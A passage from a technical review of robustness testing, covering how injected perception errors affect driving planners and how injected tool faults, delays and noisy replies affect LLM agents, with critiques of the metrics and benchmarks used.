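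That comparison is stronger evidence of a flaw in the score than in the planner. The score averages over every vehicle in view. A real detector makes mistakes on all of them, whereas the attack concentrates its errors on one vehicle at the critical moment and generally leaves the others free of error. The errors that matter most therefore barely change the score.

The team then tested whether each failure persisted when the perception errors changed. They randomly switched detections between missed and correct, added random position noise, and ran the scenarios again. As these changes grew, the share of runs that still crashed fell quickly, while the perception score fell more slowly. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the failures are relatively isolated, with equally good inputs nearby that the planner handles safely.

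This check may exaggerate the isolation. Suppose a crash depends on a gap of 48 missed detections in a row, like the one the first stage found for the left turn. If each miss has a 10% chance of becoming a detection, the chance that the whole gap survives is 0.9^48, or 0.6%. A single detection lets the tracker recognise the vehicle again and keep tracking it for a second. A long gap would therefore look like a fragile coincidence in this test, although real detectors produce long gaps whenever the cause of a miss persists.

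### What makes an error plausible

Sadeghi and colleagues also used the fitted error model to compute the likelihoods of their attacks, which ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for real detector outputs. This high ranking does not show that such failures are common, because even the most likely error pattern can be rare. For example, if a detector finds a car in 90% of frames, independently each time, the most likely sequence of 100 frames has no misses. That sequence occurs about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence has about ten misses.

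When Sadeghi and colleagues searched directly for the most likely attack on the left turn, they got 47 missed detections and 331 detections with a mean position error of 0.00 m. No real detector places boxes that precisely. The error model presumably assigns perfect placement a high enough likelihood to offset the misses, and because it scores each object and frame separately, it cannot distinguish 47 consecutive misses from 47 scattered ones. The chance of a failure depends on the total likelihood of all failing patterns, which they say nobody can compute in practice, so they cannot show whether it exceeds a safety limit.

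EMPERROR limits each latent variable separately, so it also allows very improbable combinations. Each possible detection has 32 latent variables, and at κ = 3 the search can push all of them three standard deviations from their means at once. A single variable lies at least that far out in 0.27% of random draws, but all 32 do so together in about one draw in 10^82. The penalty term discourages such combinations but does not exclude them, and the paper reports collision rates without the probabilities of the error patterns that caused them.

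A limit of κ = 1 is much stricter. Every pattern it allows has at least roughly the probability density of a typical random draw. But all 32 variables of one detection fall within one standard deviation in only about one random draw in 200,000, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce even these patterns. Some latent variables may have little effect on the boxes. If so, the figures overstate how unusual the resulting detections are.

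Hanselmann and colleagues also found that the errors in successful attacks at κ = 3 were similar in size to DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. This rules out crude attacks, such as moving a car by 20 m, but it doesn't show that the errors follow a realistic pattern. Suppose a detector misplaces an oncoming car by 20 cm in each of 20 frames. If the direction of the error is random each time, all 20 errors point away from the tested car's lane about once in a million sequences. A detector with a constant bias in that direction has the same average error, but its errors point that way in every sequence.

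### Flukes or a brittle planner

Failures close to perfect perception are to be expected even in a planner that almost never fails. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this for image classifiers. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

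d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, d is 2.3σ. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions n, but the distance to a typical noisy image is σ√n, which for a small image of 3,072 numbers is 55σ. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than ordinary noise. Ford and colleagues found that real classifiers came close to this prediction.

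A perception record is also a long list of numbers. The left turn has 384 possible detections, each with two position errors, a heading error and a switch for misses, which makes about 1,500 numbers. If the same geometry applies, a planner that fails in one random draw in a million fails on some inputs only 4.8σ from perfect, while a typical draw is 39σ away. A thorough search would find inputs that are closer to perfect than anything the detector produces and still cause a crash. If the failures are isolated pockets rather than everything beyond a flat boundary, random draws would hit them even less often.

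For example, Warner and colleagues ran two guided searches on a truck planner. One produced collisions in 94.6% of runs, but it used far less likely noise, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for the other search. That is a difference of roughly 600 orders of magnitude in probability. An engineer who repaired only what the first search found could spend a lot of time on errors that no sensor will ever make.

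Warner and colleagues grouped the first search's noise sequences into three clusters and calculated a representative sequence for each. These simplified sequences still caused collisions in every scenario tested. A failure that depended on a rare combination of values would be unlikely to survive such averaging, so the planner probably has a general weakness to certain drifts in the other vehicle's reported position, even though the particular noise was improbable.

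Other evidence suggests that some planners fail easily even without perception errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the true objects within the cameras' view. PDM-Closed completed 89.7% of the driving tasks, but Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, completed only 56.8%. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the driving model DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of the simulated crash-test runs that ended in a collision. For planners like these, a small injected error may cause a collision only because the plan was already bad, such as a path that passed 10 cm from a parked car. Hanselmann and colleagues could check this in their test by measuring how much clearance each path had before the search began.

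Sadeghi and colleagues also make a good case for looking at unlikely failures. Error models are never fully reliable, so a failure with negligible probability under the model may be common on the road. An example of a crash is still useful if the model is wrong, but an estimated crash probability may not be.

A tester can check whether a failure is a fluke or a weakness by varying the errors that caused it as a real detector would, with gaps that persist and offsets that drift, and seeing whether the crash still happens. Importance sampling around the failure can then estimate the probability of the whole failure region. In a simple simulator, brute force can also estimate this probability. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran about 770 million simulations of a car crossing an intersection with hand-chosen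 sensor noise to learn which failures occur. In the rarest scenario, where one run in 690,000 crashed, a search based on the cross-entropy method found no failures. In another scenario, it found many failures of kinds that were rare in the brute-force sample but missed much of that sample's variety.

The most useful evidence comes from repairing the planner and testing it again on ordinary errors. If the failures were flukes, the crash rate should stay about the same. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes a planner that generates possible failures while driving and avoids them. It crashed in about 11 of 130,000 simulated runs, compared with 29 for the original, and reached its destination just as quickly. That suggests the sampled failures were informative. However, the new planner also computes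 its path differently and chooses the most cautious of several responses near the intersection. Without a version that plans around random errors instead of failures, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

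## Measuring which errors change the decision

Most perception errors do not cause a crash, and many have no effect on the car's behaviour. Testers can therefore learn more by measuring how much each error affects the planner's decision than by counting crashes or errors. A crash count leaves out every error that doesn't cause a crash, and an error count gives a parked car missed 50 m away in the next lane the same weight as a car missed 10 m straight ahead.

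The simplest score is the distance between the path the planner chooses with the error and the path it would have chosen without it:

path change = ‖DP(W + E) − DP(W)‖

Another option is to use a loss L, which rates a path by how close it comes to other objects, for example, or how hard it brakes:

harm = L(DP(W + E), W) − L(DP(W), W)

The planner receives the flawed list in the first term, but the loss evaluates both paths against the true scene. Both scores evaluate only a single decision. To measure its consequences, the tester has to run a closed-loop test and record collisions or the smallest distance to another vehicle.

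### A changed plan need not be a worse one

Suppose a planner always passes parked vehicles at 1 m. If the detector reports a parked truck half a metre too far into the lane, the car passes the real truck at 1.5 m. If it reports the truck half a metre too close to the kerb, the car passes at 0.5 m. Both errors shift the path by half a metre, but only the error towards the kerb brings the car closer to the truck. If a cyclist is coming the other way, the error into the lane might be the dangerous one, so the loss has to cover everything in the true scene.

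In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed an early planner-based score called PKL. It measures how far a learned planner's output on detected objects diverges from its output on the true objects, so it registers harmless changes in that output as well as harmful ones. TIP, which Li and Yang proposed in 2023, models the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility and measures how perception errors affect that choice.

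*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* checks how well these scores predict a better decision. It compares a cheap version of a camera detector, which works on low-resolution images, with a full version of the same detector. For each score, it picks the 20% of nuScenes frames in which the full version improves the score most. It then calculates what share of the largest possible reduction in a downstream loss comes from using the full version in those frames:

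| Downstream loss | PKL | TIP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner's distance from its own plan on true objects | 87% | 85% | 12% |
| Same planner's distance from the human driver's path | 36% | 38% | 6% |
| Braking errors of a separate controller | 24% | 17% | 12% |

Both scores do well in the first row, which is close to what PKL measures by definition. They are much worse at predicting whether the path gets closer to the human driver's, and worse still for the braking controller. Distance from the human's path doesn't measure safety either, since a careful driver could have passed the truck at 1 m or at 1.5 m.

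### Better detection and worse decisions

The braking controller in that comparison considers only objects that overlap a 2.4 m wide corridor in front of the car. It calculates the braking needed to stop 2 m behind the most pressing one, then maintains the car's speed, slows it down or brakes hard. Its loss penalises too little braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command.

In two of the nuScenes frames, the full detector finds a bus that the low-compute detector misses. One bus is in the corridor, and the controller correctly slows down. The other is outside the corridor, but the full detector places it inside, so the controller brakes hard unnecessarily. An accuracy score that counts missed objects would improve in both frames.

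Switching to the full detector changed the braking loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames from 850 nuScenes scenes, and increased it in 46.9% of those 2,893. The total loss fell by 1.1%, with a 95% interval from a 17% fall to an 18% rise.

The nuPlan test described earlier gave similar shares. The switch made PDM-Closed's safety loss worse in 20 of the 45 situations where it had any effect (44.4%). The same detections can matter much less to a different planner. The Intelligent Driver Model's loss changed in only five of the 1,440 situations and got worse in two.

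The share of affected frames that an upgrade harms, even at 45%, is a poor measure of whether the upgrade is worthwhile. Three clear upgrades harmed 41% to 44% of affected frames, while two swaps between detectors that find about the same number of objects harmed 45.5% and 52.4%. The share also ignores the size of each change. For PDM-Closed, the total harm was a third of the total benefit, so the full detector reduced the safety loss by 9.8%.

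Much of the harm can come from poor position estimates for correctly detected objects. In KITTI recordings, a controller that plans both steering and speed did worse with the full detector in 48.4% of affected frames. That figure fell to 3.0% when the correctly detected objects were given their true positions.

### The same total error in different places

It is hard to hold the total error constant while moving it from one object to another in recorded traffic. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, did this in a small artificial world. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six matter: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour and the position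 of an object that moves at random.

The agent plans with a model that predicts how each action would change the twelve numbers. This model replaces the detector as the upstream component. Wang and colleagues started with a perfect model and added noise to its predictions, setting the noise level separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They tested 48 combinations of noise levels in 300 episodes each.

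Two of these models had almost the same total squared error, 0.151 and 0.152. One had all its noise on the irrelevant numbers, and the agent succeeded in 97% of episodes, as often as with the perfect model. The other had most of its noise on the relevant numbers, and the agent succeeded in 37%. Across all 48 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. For error in the relevant numbers alone, it was −0.98.

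The 60-point gap is largely due to the design. The planner rates predicted states by only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others cannot affect it. Which numbers are relevant also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, and colour noise that had been harmless in the first task reduced success from 97% to 82%.

The models that learned from data are a better test, but neither total error nor relevant error reliably ranked seven of them. The one with the smallest relevant error succeeded in only 4% of episodes. Another model, trained on random moves, had rarely seen the agent pick up the key and did not learn that the agent would then be carrying it. The door therefore never opened in its predictions, and the agent never reached the goal, even though the model's total error was no larger than that of noisy models that succeeded 97% of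 the time. A score that measures error on the right variables can still miss an error at a critical step.

### Converting errors into braking

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score errors without running a planner. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid it. For a phantom, they calculate the speed the car would lose by braking for it. If the car's speed is v, the phantom's speed is v_p, the distance is R and the reaction time is t, the required braking is

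a = (v − v_p)² / (2(R − (v − v_p)t))

The speed loss is the average deceleration a multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. For a car at 8 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary phantom 25 m ahead requires braking at 1.4 m/s². Two seconds of such braking would slow the car by 2.8 m/s, or 10 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if it requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, twice the limit for comfortable braking. A phantom is critical if it slows the car by at least 2.5 m/s. They applied the scores to three perception systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, and report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. Their counts imply different ranges for the critical limits, with 68% to 81% of misses and 87% to 99.7% of phantoms below them. The published range may refer to the lower limits for a "safe" error, which are 2 m/s² for misses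 and 1 m/s for phantoms.

Most errors would require little response from the car, and the share rated critical is probably too high because the method's initial check for whether a collision is physically possible ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that the method rated critical were outside the test car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side.

The speed loss is also not a literal prediction. The worst phantom had a speed loss of 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. The formula takes the car's motion from the recording, in which nobody braked for the phantom, so it counts the same braking again in every frame. The score is still useful for comparing perception systems. On nuScenes, a system built around the tracker AB3DMOT reported about 10% fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused 51% more unnecessary braking.

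### From one decision to a whole drive

Scores for single decisions may not predict what happens over a longer drive. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* includes a check in which PDM-Closed kept driving for eight seconds after the choice of detector. In the 70 cases where that choice changed the safety loss over the eight seconds, the single-decision score had the right sign 57% of the time (95% interval 40% to 73%), so it may have been no better than chance.

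*Beyond the Benchmark* explains one such disagreement. Training a planner further to maximise an open-loop score raised that score from 0.784 to 0.809, but closed-loop success fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. The planner tended to start each path about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. A fast start has little effect on the open-loop score, which is based on a whole path of several seconds. In closed loop, the car drives only the first half-second of each path before the planner makes a new one, so the extra speed builds up.

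The same work passed the outputs of three released camera detectors to two planners, which then drove for 16 seconds in closed loop. Each detector ran once as released and once with corrections for the new vehicle's cameras. Accuracy here is mean average precision for vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the object list | Accuracy | Success, PDM-Closed | Success, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
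| True objects in camera view | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| StreamPETR, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| StreamPETR, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Sparse4D, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Sparse4D, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Autoware's detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Autoware's detector, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

PDM-Closed improved with every correction, though not in proportion to the gain in accuracy. Diffusion Planner did not improve when the accuracy of Autoware's detector doubled, and it did slightly better on four of the six flawed object lists than on the true objects. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Diffusion Planner also failed often on true objects, which makes its success rate an insensitive measure of perception errors.

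#### A robot that ignores its camera

Open-loop tests can also make a controller look robust when it isn't. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated robot arms to copy human demonstrations, such as picking up a can, while adding random noise to the can's reported position. The human demonstrators could see where the can really was and steered towards it, so the position of the robot's hand also revealed roughly where the can was. The trained controller combines this clue with the noisy reading and gives the reading a weight of

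α = V / (V + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and V is the variance of the controller's error when it infers the can's position from the hand alone. For one type of controller, V was about 48 mm², so s = 12 mm gives α = 48/(48 + 144) = 0.25. In an open-loop test on recorded hand positions, an error in the reading changes this controller's action a quarter as much as it would for a controller trained without noise.

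In closed loop, the controller moves the hand itself, so the hand's position reflects where the controller already believed the can to be and is no longer independent evidence. Malili added a constant 10 mm error to the readings and measured how far the robot's aim shifted. The shift was larger than α predicted in all 15 controllers that qualified for the comparison, and eight of them followed the false reading almost completely.

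Low sensitivity also went with low success, even when the readings were perfect:

| Noise in training | Open-loop sensitivity α | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.53 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.35 | 76% |
| 12 mm | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.14 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.09 | 22% |

The controllers that seemed most robust in open loop failed most often in closed loop, so someone who had measured only the change in the action would have chosen the worst controller in the table. The experiment does not prove that low sensitivity causes the failures, because the amount of training noise predicts success just as well as α does. The noise was also synthetic and independent from one moment to the next.

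### Comparing errors by type

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, use closed-loop outcomes to compare six types of error, which they call hallucinations. Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other vehicles. They ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, and estimated how each type changed the odds of a collision:

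| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle disappears | 5.20 |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.92 |
| All positions rotate around the car | 2.52 |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| The object list arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong | 1.46 (not significant) |

Errors that lasted for a whole run raised the odds by a factor of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for errors that came and went. This agrees with the earlier evidence on persistent misses.

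Nascimento and colleagues also report that every type of error, including wrong distances, reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle, and they take this as a sign of hidden risk. This result is doubtful. For the lasting errors, a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether the error occurred. The probability ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so about 82% of these runs contained no injected error. Yet the smallest distance in these runs averaged 1.73 m below the baseline of 8.62 m. If the error-free runs matched the baseline, the rest would have to average 9.5 m below it, which is a negative distance. Something else apparently differed between the two sets of simulations. The collision figures are more believable, because the odds of a collision did not rise when the probability of an error was 1% or 5% and were 8.5 times the baseline at 50%.

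The ranking of error types depends heavily on settings the experimenters chose by hand. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating all positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but the same rotation to the left did not raise them. Hiding the third vehicle in the row, or adding a phantom in its place, cut the odds to about a quarter of the baseline, probably because of how traffic was spaced in this one scenario. These results therefore do not establish that missed vehicles are generally almost three times as dangerous as delays.

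A model fitted to recordings, like the one in *PEM*, can show which errors matter most for a particular car. Hand-set errors cannot, but they are better for finding how large or long an error has to be before the planner fails.

### When errors improve the score

Wrong inputs can even raise a component's score on a test. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, where one part's position can block another. The model has up to 20 moves to work out the order that releases the last part. In a simulated version, Zenkri and Brock told OpenAI's GPT-4o the opposite of what its move had done, with a probability they varied from 0 to 60%.

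With correct reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of 30 trials. Success peaked at roughly two-thirds of trials when 40% of the reports were false. The model tended to repeat the same sequence of moves, and false reports probably helped by breaking these loops. Loops were least common at 40%, and success was lower where loops were more common (r = −0.69). The peak is the best of six rates of false reports, each tested in only 30 trials, so its position and height are uncertain. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be less prone to such loops.

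One common way to score robustness is to divide the success rate with errors by the success rate without them. GPT-4o would score 2.85 here despite failing three times out of four on correct inputs, so a high ratio can be misleading and has to be read together with success on correct inputs. A useful control would be to give the model correct reports but replace some of its moves with random ones. If that raised success as much as the errors did, the improvement would come from breaking the loops, not from an ability to handle false information.

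## Injecting faults between an agent and its tools

Zenkri and Brock could falsify the reports that GPT-4o received because they had built the puzzle. An agent in everyday use calls tools that other people run, such as a map service or a company database, and a tester usually cannot make these fail on demand. The tester can instead intercept the agent's calls and change the replies. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool calls and replies, so one program that intercepts MCP messages can test many agents.

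### A proxy that answers for the tool

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built such a program, a proxy called MCP-Injector. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy connects to the real server as if it were the agent, so neither side needs changes. For every call, the proxy reads the tool's name and arguments, then either lets the call through or selects, injects and logs a fault. It can delay the reply, drop it, replace it with an error message or alter its contents. The proxy can return an error message without contacting the real server, but to alter a reply it has to forward the call and wait for the result.

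At the first tool call of a run, the proxy draws a fault from a weighted list. In one test run, a user asks about upcoming AI conferences, and the agent calls a tool named get_events. The proxy returns an access-denied error that looks as if it came from the server. The agent writes in its reasoning, "Since tool calls failed, I must rely on my knowledge", and answers from memory. Another language model, acting as judge, scores the answer 9.4 out of 10. Nobody could tell from the score that the tool had failed, but the proxy's log records the failure.

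The proxy's presence alone could also disturb the agent, so Iannillo and colleagues ran every task with the proxy in place but injecting no faults. The scores did not differ significantly from those without a proxy, and the proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call.

### How long a fault lasts

A permanent fault, such as a revoked password, affects every matching call until somebody repairs the cause, so repeating the call before then doesn't help. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, clears without intervention, so repeating the call is the right response. In MCP-Injector, a transient fault affects a single call. An intermittent fault recurs in bursts, like the errors from an overloaded server.

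Tests define transient faults differently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) call a fault transient if each retry has a 50% chance of success. They tested DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 3.1 models on tasks with real files and databases, and gave every task a second route to the answer. The agents answered correctly in 60.0% of runs with timeouts, which are transient, and in 6.6% of runs where the operating system denied permission, which is permanent. But they also answered correctly in 58.6% of runs with a permanent "not found" error. How hard a fault is to handle therefore depends on whether the agent has another way to get the data and finds it, not only on how long the fault lasts.

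### A fault mix from bug reports

A fault profile lists the faults to inject, how often each occurs relative to the others, and how long each lasts. Many testers choose these values by hand. Iannillo and colleagues took their values from GitHub discussions in which developers report and fix bugs.

They collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers in September 2025 and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each, for a total of 103,166 threads. (An issue is usually a bug report, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code.) They filtered these by keyword and removed duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages, which left 57,240. GPT-4o then classified each thread by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. To check the labels, two researchers independently classified 117 of the threads, and agreement was high (Cohen's κ of 0.93 for the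 kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration, where 1 is perfect agreement).

About three-quarters of the threads did not describe a failure at all. The mix comes from the 13,824 that described one clearly enough to use:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about a third of its words replaced | 13.7% |
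| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call hangs | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The real reply, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A reply with small changes to about 8% of its words | 1.4% |

Of these faults, 91.3% are permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. These percentages come from the reports, but Iannillo and colleagues chose the 30-second delay and the amount of altered text themselves.

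They also warn that the mix reflects reported incidents, not how often tools fail in operation. People tend to report failures they can reproduce. Suppose a server handles a million calls a month, and 1% fail because of momentary timeouts that nobody reports. A bug in a rarely used tool breaks another 100 calls, and one user reports it. The mined mix would then be 100% permanent, although 99% of the failed calls were transient. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the tool that injected only permanent faults, states that most incidents in production are transient. The newer paper therefore calls its mix a stress profile. It also points out that 61.4% of 520 software faults from NASA missions were reproducible, but that figure is well below 91.3% and counts defects, not failed calls.

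The reports contain even less information about intermittent faults. Iannillo and colleagues planned to use a two-state chain like the one that Piazzoni and colleagues fitted to missed objects. With a for the chance that a working tool fails at the next call and d for the chance that a failing one recovers, they set

a / (a + d) = intermittent reports / (intermittent + permanent reports)

The left side is the share of calls that fail while the fault is present, but the right side is the share of reported faults that are intermittent. For explicit errors, the right side is 669 / (669 + 9,075), or 6.9%, so a tool that fails on every second call would still be assigned 6.9%. Piazzoni and colleagues could estimate their chain because they had a record of every frame, but bug reports rarely include how many consecutive calls failed. The finished program also used *a* differently from the plan,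 which made intermittent faults rarer still. They produced only 6 of the 1,905 faults that the proxy injected, while permanent ones made up 99.5%.

### The 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues generated 25 multi-step tasks with MCP-Bench, a benchmark for tool use. They tested two OpenAI models with openly available weights, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination of task, model and framework three times without the proxy, three times with an idle proxy and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

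The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle proxy to 3.23 with faults. Depending on the model and framework, 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still ended with an answer, but the answers were worse. In the runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%.

The size of this fall depends heavily on the decision to apply every fault in the list to all of the server's tools. Because each task provides only one server, a bug that one user reported in one tool becomes a fault in every tool the agent has, and a permanent fault lasts until the end of the run. In most runs the agent had no reliable way to get the data, so the score largely reflects how much the model could answer from memory. The unit-conversion task lost 19% of its score, while a task that needed live data about games lost 97%. Agents that made no tool calls could not encounter a fault, and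 one of them scored 9.3 by converting all the units itself.

#### Does a larger model cope better?

The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance". With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but the larger one also finished slightly fewer without faults (96.9% against 99.1%). The difference with faults may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 9.3 percentage points. When the larger model did finish, its answers scored higher (3.68 against 3.26).

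To compare the models' tolerance of faults, Iannillo and colleagues divided each run's score with faults by its score without them. The two models' ratios differed by only 0.009, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the average score with faults was about 0.4 of the score without them, the interval includes a very large advantage for either model. The experiment found no benefit from size, but it is too imprecise to rule one out. The two models also scored about the same without faults, so these tasks could hardly distinguish them even then.

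#### Frameworks

The choice of framework affected what the agent did after a failed call. MCP-Bench's own agent, which makes a new plan in each round, called a different tool after 68% of failures. The LangChain agent stopped calling tools and answered after 44% of failures, and the OpenAI Agents SDK agent did so after 49%. Switching tools usually led to the same fault again, though it would be sensible if only one tool were broken. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the larger model never worked out whether a fault was permanent. In one run, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

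The agent in LangChain kept the largest share of its score, but the evidence that frameworks matter is only suggestive. The agent that replanned also made more calls, so it encountered more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in the OpenAI framework.

### One fault in every task

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of 22 fault types to a documented failure. In one GitHub issue, for example, a default setting in LangChain let an agent wait forever for a slow tool. Zhou and colleagues applied the faults one at a time to 199 single-step tasks, producing 3,522 altered tasks.

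Only six of the types are faults in a tool's reply: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, a malformed reply and a parameter that is no longer valid. The program injects one of these at the first tool call of every sample and gives the model another turn. The other types reword the request or the tool descriptions, add confusing tools, or give a tool a misleading name and a misleading advertised speed or cost.

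A GitHub issue shows that a fault has happened, but not how often. Injecting the fault in every sample measures the loss when it occurs. If a fault lowers the score by 30 percentage points but occurs in 1% of tasks, the average loss in use is 0.3 percentage points.

The benchmark covers 21 models. This table gives the losses for six of them in percentage points, each with a margin of error of about 7 points:

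| Model | Accuracy without faults | Typos and rewording | Confusing tools | Misleading names and descriptions | Error at first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
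| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3% | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |

The larger Qwen3 and LoopTool models do better than the smaller ones on clean tasks, but their performance drops more when the first call fails. All of these models are small or, as of late 2026, old, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models.

The scoring rule for failed calls is also debatable. A model gets full credit if it calls the correct tool again and none if it gives up. This makes sense after a timeout, but after a refused login, repeating the call would normally achieve nothing and telling the user would be better. One 3-billion-parameter model replied with text instead of a new call in 47% of its failures, often suggesting that the user try again later. Some of those replies would be reasonable in practice.

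### Noise tuned to do harm

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived five kinds of tool noise from logs of interactions between users and agents: failed calls, incomplete replies, factual errors, misleading content and irrelevant material. They also derived five kinds of user noise, such as ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

A language model G rewrites each user message or tool reply x according to a prompt θ. Wang and colleagues did not choose the prompt to reproduce the errors in the logs. They repeatedly revised it to do as much harm as possible to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3:

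θ* = argmax_θ loss(o3, G(x; θ)), provided that the task remains solvable

They then used the same prompt, unchanged, for every model. Requiring that a solution still exist is an advantage over MCP-Injector's all-tool faults, because a failure is then better evidence about the agent. But only the error categories come from the logs. The tester selected the errors themselves for their harm, as in the search by Hanselmann and colleagues, so the results can't be used to estimate performance in ordinary use.

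Success rates fell on two benchmarks of customer-service and everyday tasks. All the models in this table except GPT-4.1 reason at length before they answer:

| Model | τ²-bench, no noise | τ²-bench, tool noise | VitaBench, no noise | VitaBench, tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 53% | 45% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 57% | 51% | 41% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 47% | 34% |
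| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 37% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 41% | 31% |

Qwen3-Max scored highest on τ²-bench without noise, but with noise it fell behind three other models in this table. The noise was tuned to hurt o3 in particular, yet o3 lost a smaller share of its τ²-bench score than any other model. Either the tuned noise transfers well to other models or the tuning added little. A run with untuned noise would distinguish between these explanations.

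Wang and colleagues tested eight models both with and without extended reasoning, and under tool noise on τ²-bench, six of them lost a smaller share of their score with it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 22% of its score with reasoning and 32% without. These results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are often less robust than others, which it attributes to their constructing elaborate explanations for the noise.

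Failed calls did more harm than any other kind of tool noise. For most models, noise was most damaging in the middle of a task. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left near the end. If so, a test that injects a fault only at the first call may understate the harm.

### Training on faults

The same faults can also be used for training. Zhou and colleagues borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, where a robot trains under randomly varied conditions so that real ones are less likely to be unfamiliar. They created ToolRL-DR from ToolRL, an existing training method that rewards a model for calling the right tool with the right parameters, by replacing its 4,000 clean examples with about as many altered ones. The alterations included rewording, misleading descriptions and confusing tools, but no failed calls.

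For a 3-billion-parameter model, the loss from misleading descriptions fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed the same. The loss from failed calls also fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though its training included none. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. Their failure counts support this explanation, since cases where the model gave up after an error fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. But their scoring rule always rewards another attempt. With a permanent fault, the same persistence could lead to many useless calls.

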